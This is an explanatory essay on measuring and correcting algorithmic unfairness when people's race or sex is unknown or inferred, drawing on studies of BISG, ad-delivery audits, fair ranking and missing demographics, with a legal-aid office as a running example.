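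### Reporting every gap the data allow

Kallus and colleagues propose giving a range instead of a single figure. The auditor has one dataset with postcodes and decisions and another with postcodes and groups. For each postcode, she therefore knows the share of clients sent to mediation, s, and the share who belong to A, t, but not how many people are in both sets. That overlap has to satisfy

max(0, s + t − 1) ≤ overlap ≤ min(s, t)

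When the member of staff sorts clients by group, 80% of northerners go to mediation and 80% of northerners belong to A, so between 60% and 80% of northerners are in A and go to mediation. In the south both shares are 20%, so between 0% and 20% of southerners are in A and go to mediation. Across both regions, between 60 and 100 of the 100 clients in A went to mediation. The office sent 100 people there in total, so between 0 and 40 came from B. The gap between the groups could be anywhere from 20 to 100 percentage points, so the auditor can rule out equal treatment even though she can't tell how large the gap is.

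If the office had sent 60% of northerners and 40% of southerners to mediation, the gap could be anywhere from 20 points in favour of B to 60 points in favour of A, so the data would not show which group was more likely to get mediation. If the office had decided entirely by postcode, the gap would be exactly 60 points in favour of A.

A bigger sample does little to narrow the range of possible gaps. Kallus and colleagues tested the method on 14,903 mortgage applications from people with incomes up to $100,000, using county and income as proxies for race. Every range contained the true gap, but the ranges were wide and all included zero. Sampling error added little to their width. Combining income with county barely narrowed the ranges.

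Better proxies make unequal treatment easier to detect. The researchers also used data on 4,891 patients to examine an algorithm that recommends high or low doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. They asked whether the algorithm was equally likely to recommend a high dose to patients who needed one, regardless of their race. Genetic variants that affect the right dose are also strongly related to race. With those variants as proxies, the range clearly showed that the algorithm served Asian patients worse, but the comparison between White and Black patients remained unclear.

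An auditor of preference predictions may have to guess both people's groups and their preferences, and the estimated range for the disparity between groups could then easily be too wide to use.

Researchers usually report a single estimate of a disparity, which may still correctly show which group is worse off. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2025), in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, cite a study of Uber users in which guesses of race produced large errors in the size of disparities but could still be useful for this purpose.

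### An audit of online advertising

A social media company decides which members of an advertiser's chosen audience see an ad. To test whether this decision depends on race, outside auditors run two ads at the same time for the same audience. One might be a job ad they suspect the platform will steer towards White users, and the other a neutral ad. They compare the share of Black users among the people who saw each ad. Running both ads together rules out other explanations for a difference, such as who happened to be online.

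Auditors normally build the audience from voter records, but only a few US states record race in them. Imana and colleagues examined what happens when auditors infer race with BISG instead. To measure its errors, they applied it to 100,000 voters in North Carolina, whose records include race. With a cut-off of 50%, about 47% of the people it labelled Black were White and 3% belonged to other groups. Of those it labelled White, 14% were Black. By the formula for mistakes unrelated to treatment, errors of this size would shrink the measured gap to little more than a third of the true gap.

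The researchers then simulated ads with different amounts of racial skew. With an audience of 10,000, about 650 people saw each ad. An audit that ignored the labelling errors missed the skew when Black users saw the job ad at roughly 74% to 92% of the neutral rate and White users saw it correspondingly more often. An audit using people's true race would have detected it. Larger audiences and stricter cut-offs narrowed the range of skew that the audit missed, though a stricter cut-off also excludes more people from the audience.

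The correction has to use totals because platforms don't tell advertisers which users saw an ad. It uses these totals and BISG's known error rates to infer how often the platform showed the ad to each group, then estimates how many Black and White users saw it. In the simulations, the corrected audit detected the skews that the uncorrected audit missed.

Some of that success may be misleading, because the correction almost triples both the measured gap and the effect of chance. Applying the significance test to the corrected numbers as if the auditor had observed them directly could therefore give a significant result even where there is no skew. The simulations used expected error rates, and Imana and colleagues leave random variation in those errors to future work. The legal-aid auditor faces the same problem on a smaller scale. If she corrects a gap of 36 points to 60, a margin of error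 of 5 points grows to more than 8.

Imana and colleagues also prove that labelling errors can hide skew but never exaggerate it. The proof assumes that the platform responds to people's true race, regardless of whether BISG labels them correctly. If the platform also uses neighbourhood to choose who sees an ad, labelling errors are related to ad delivery, and the result may not hold. An audit would need to check this assumption, perhaps in a state that records voters' race.

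### Correcting decisions with guessed groups

Some systems use guesses about race to change decisions as well as to measure them. After a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department, Meta built a system that adjusts who sees ads for housing, jobs and credit. It uses BISG to estimate the racial make-up of the people who have seen an ad.

Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson (2021), in *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference*, tested how such corrections can fail. They used a LinkedIn algorithm that reorders a list of people so that each group gets at least its proportional share of the top places. For example, a group that makes up 10% of the list must have at least one of the first 10 places and two of the first 20. They applied the algorithm to rankings of chess players, start-up founders and equestrian athletes, guessing each person's race and gender from their name or photograph. For comparison,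 they used each person's stated gender and the race that paid online workers perceived in the photograph.

The algorithm made the rankings much fairer when it used these comparison labels. The results were usually worse with guessed labels, and one chess ranking became less fair than the original. The software had labelled 15 White men and two Asian men as Hispanic, and three Hispanic men as White, so places meant for Hispanic men went to other people and Hispanic men were even less represented than before. The overall quality of the ranking hardly changed, so a company that monitored only quality would not have noticed the loss of fairness.

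Small groups are especially vulnerable to such mistakes. Suppose 20 people on a list of 1,000 belong to a minority. If software recognises all 20 but also mislabels 2% of the other 980, it will be 98% accurate overall, but about half of the 40 or so people it places in the minority won't belong there. If these labels were used to allocate places reserved for the minority, half of those places could go to the wrong people.

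*Impact on bias mitigation algorithms to variations in inferred sensitive attribute uncertainty* reported more favourable results. It tested six methods of reducing bias on three datasets, using guesses of race or gender with different levels of accuracy. When the guesses were reasonably accurate, the corrected models were fairer than an uncorrected standard model and about as accurate. This study used only two categories for race and two for gender, while the ranking study combined race and gender into smaller groups, which may explain part of the difference. As with demographic profiles, a developer would need to check how a correction affects each group before using it.

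### When some groups are more likely to withhold the answer

Often only some people state their race or sex. If willingness to answer depends on treatment, it distorts the treatment gap among those who answer. A lower response rate in B than in A does not distort the gap by itself. Suppose that everyone in A states their group, but in B only 20% of the 80 clients sent to a hearing do so, compared with 80% of the 20 sent to mediation. The auditor then has 16 clients from B in each category and concludes that half of B went to mediation, when only 20% did. The 60-point gap between A and B therefore appears to be 30 points.

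Differences in how often groups answer also cause a problem when a model learns from the people who answered and guesses the groups of everyone else. Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness Risks for Group-Conditionally Missing Demographics*, developed a method that estimates how often each group withholds this information while it learns to classify people. They tested it by deleting information from complete datasets. In one test on income data, they hid gender for 20% of one gender and 40% of the other. The method estimated 32% and 35%, a gap of 3 percentage points instead of 20. It did better when they hid 40% and 80%, with estimates of 43% and 86%.

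The method generally balanced accuracy and fairness better than the alternatives, even where its estimates of withholding were poor. But the researchers deleted information at random within each group, whereas real people may withhold it because of how someone has treated them. The tests therefore don't show that the method would correct the error in the office example.

A model that guesses people's groups while being trained to meet a fairness target can also meet that target by changing its guesses. The office's software could make its 60-point gap disappear by moving clients between the guessed groups until half of each had gone to mediation, without changing what happened to anyone. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fairness with Limited Demographics via Disentangled Learning*, warn about this and stop the fairness target from influencing the guesses. Jiang and colleagues take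 the same precaution. An auditor should ask for evidence of this precaution whenever a company measures fairness with groups that its own model has inferred.

Methods that don't use race or sex at all may not find the groups the law protects. Wang, Yin and colleagues write in their survey that methods designed to help the people a model serves worst may focus on unusual cases instead of disadvantaged communities.

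### Is the audit itself profiling?

BISG draws a conclusion about someone from facts she shares with other people, which is what critics dislike about demographic predictors. A lender may use it to infer the race of an applicant who deliberately left that question blank. The lender's list of guesses could leak, or reach the staff who decide on loans. Imana and colleagues note that inferred race may also count as personal data that requires consent under the GDPR.

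The best defence of guessing applicants' race in an audit is that the guesses are used to measure unequal treatment, not to decide who gets a loan. If BISG mislabels an applicant, an average changes slightly and her loan stays the same. This defence holds only if the guesses never reach the people or software making decisions, so it doesn't cover systems like Meta's, which act on them. It also doesn't address the objection of someone who doesn't want to be classified at all.

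Asking people to state their group meets that objection, since they can refuse. It would also be easy for the office, because its auditor is already telephoning clients to ask what they want. With answers from 200 clients in each group, she could estimate the 60-point gap to within about 8 points. Fewer answers could still improve an audit based on guesses about group, by showing how often the guesses are wrong and whether clients from A and B with the same postcode are treated differently.

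But self-description is not always the right measure. Ghosh and colleagues give the example of Airbnb, which uses the race people perceive from guests' names and photographs to study discrimination by hosts. A prejudiced host reacts to the names and photographs, and doesn't know how guests would describe their own race.

People may be more willing to answer if the organisation never sees their answers. A trusted outside body could keep a record of each client's group, receive the office's decisions and send back only two percentages. Cryptographic methods can go further by letting several parties calculate a result without showing one another their data. According to the 2025 study of bias-reduction methods, however, one version is hard to use in practice because all the parties have to be online at the same time. Apple has analysed demographic information on users' own devices to avoid collecting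 it centrally. None of these arrangements can supply the answers of people who still choose not to give them.

An auditor can also work only with totals. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) uses quantification, which estimates a group's share of a set of people without trying to classify each person correctly. The office's auditor could estimate A's share of the clients sent to mediation and of those sent to hearings, then calculate the treatment gap from the two. The estimate may still depend on personal details, and totals for very small groups can expose their members. If a report shows that nobody from a group of two got mediation, anyone who knows those two people can tell that both were sent to hearings.

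The auditor should therefore ask people their race or sex where possible, and guess only when she can't ask, as with decisions made years ago. She can delete the individual guesses once she has calculated the totals. Refusing to guess when she can't ask would protect clients from an unwanted classification, but it might leave the members of B with no way to show that the office had sent four in five of them to a hearing.
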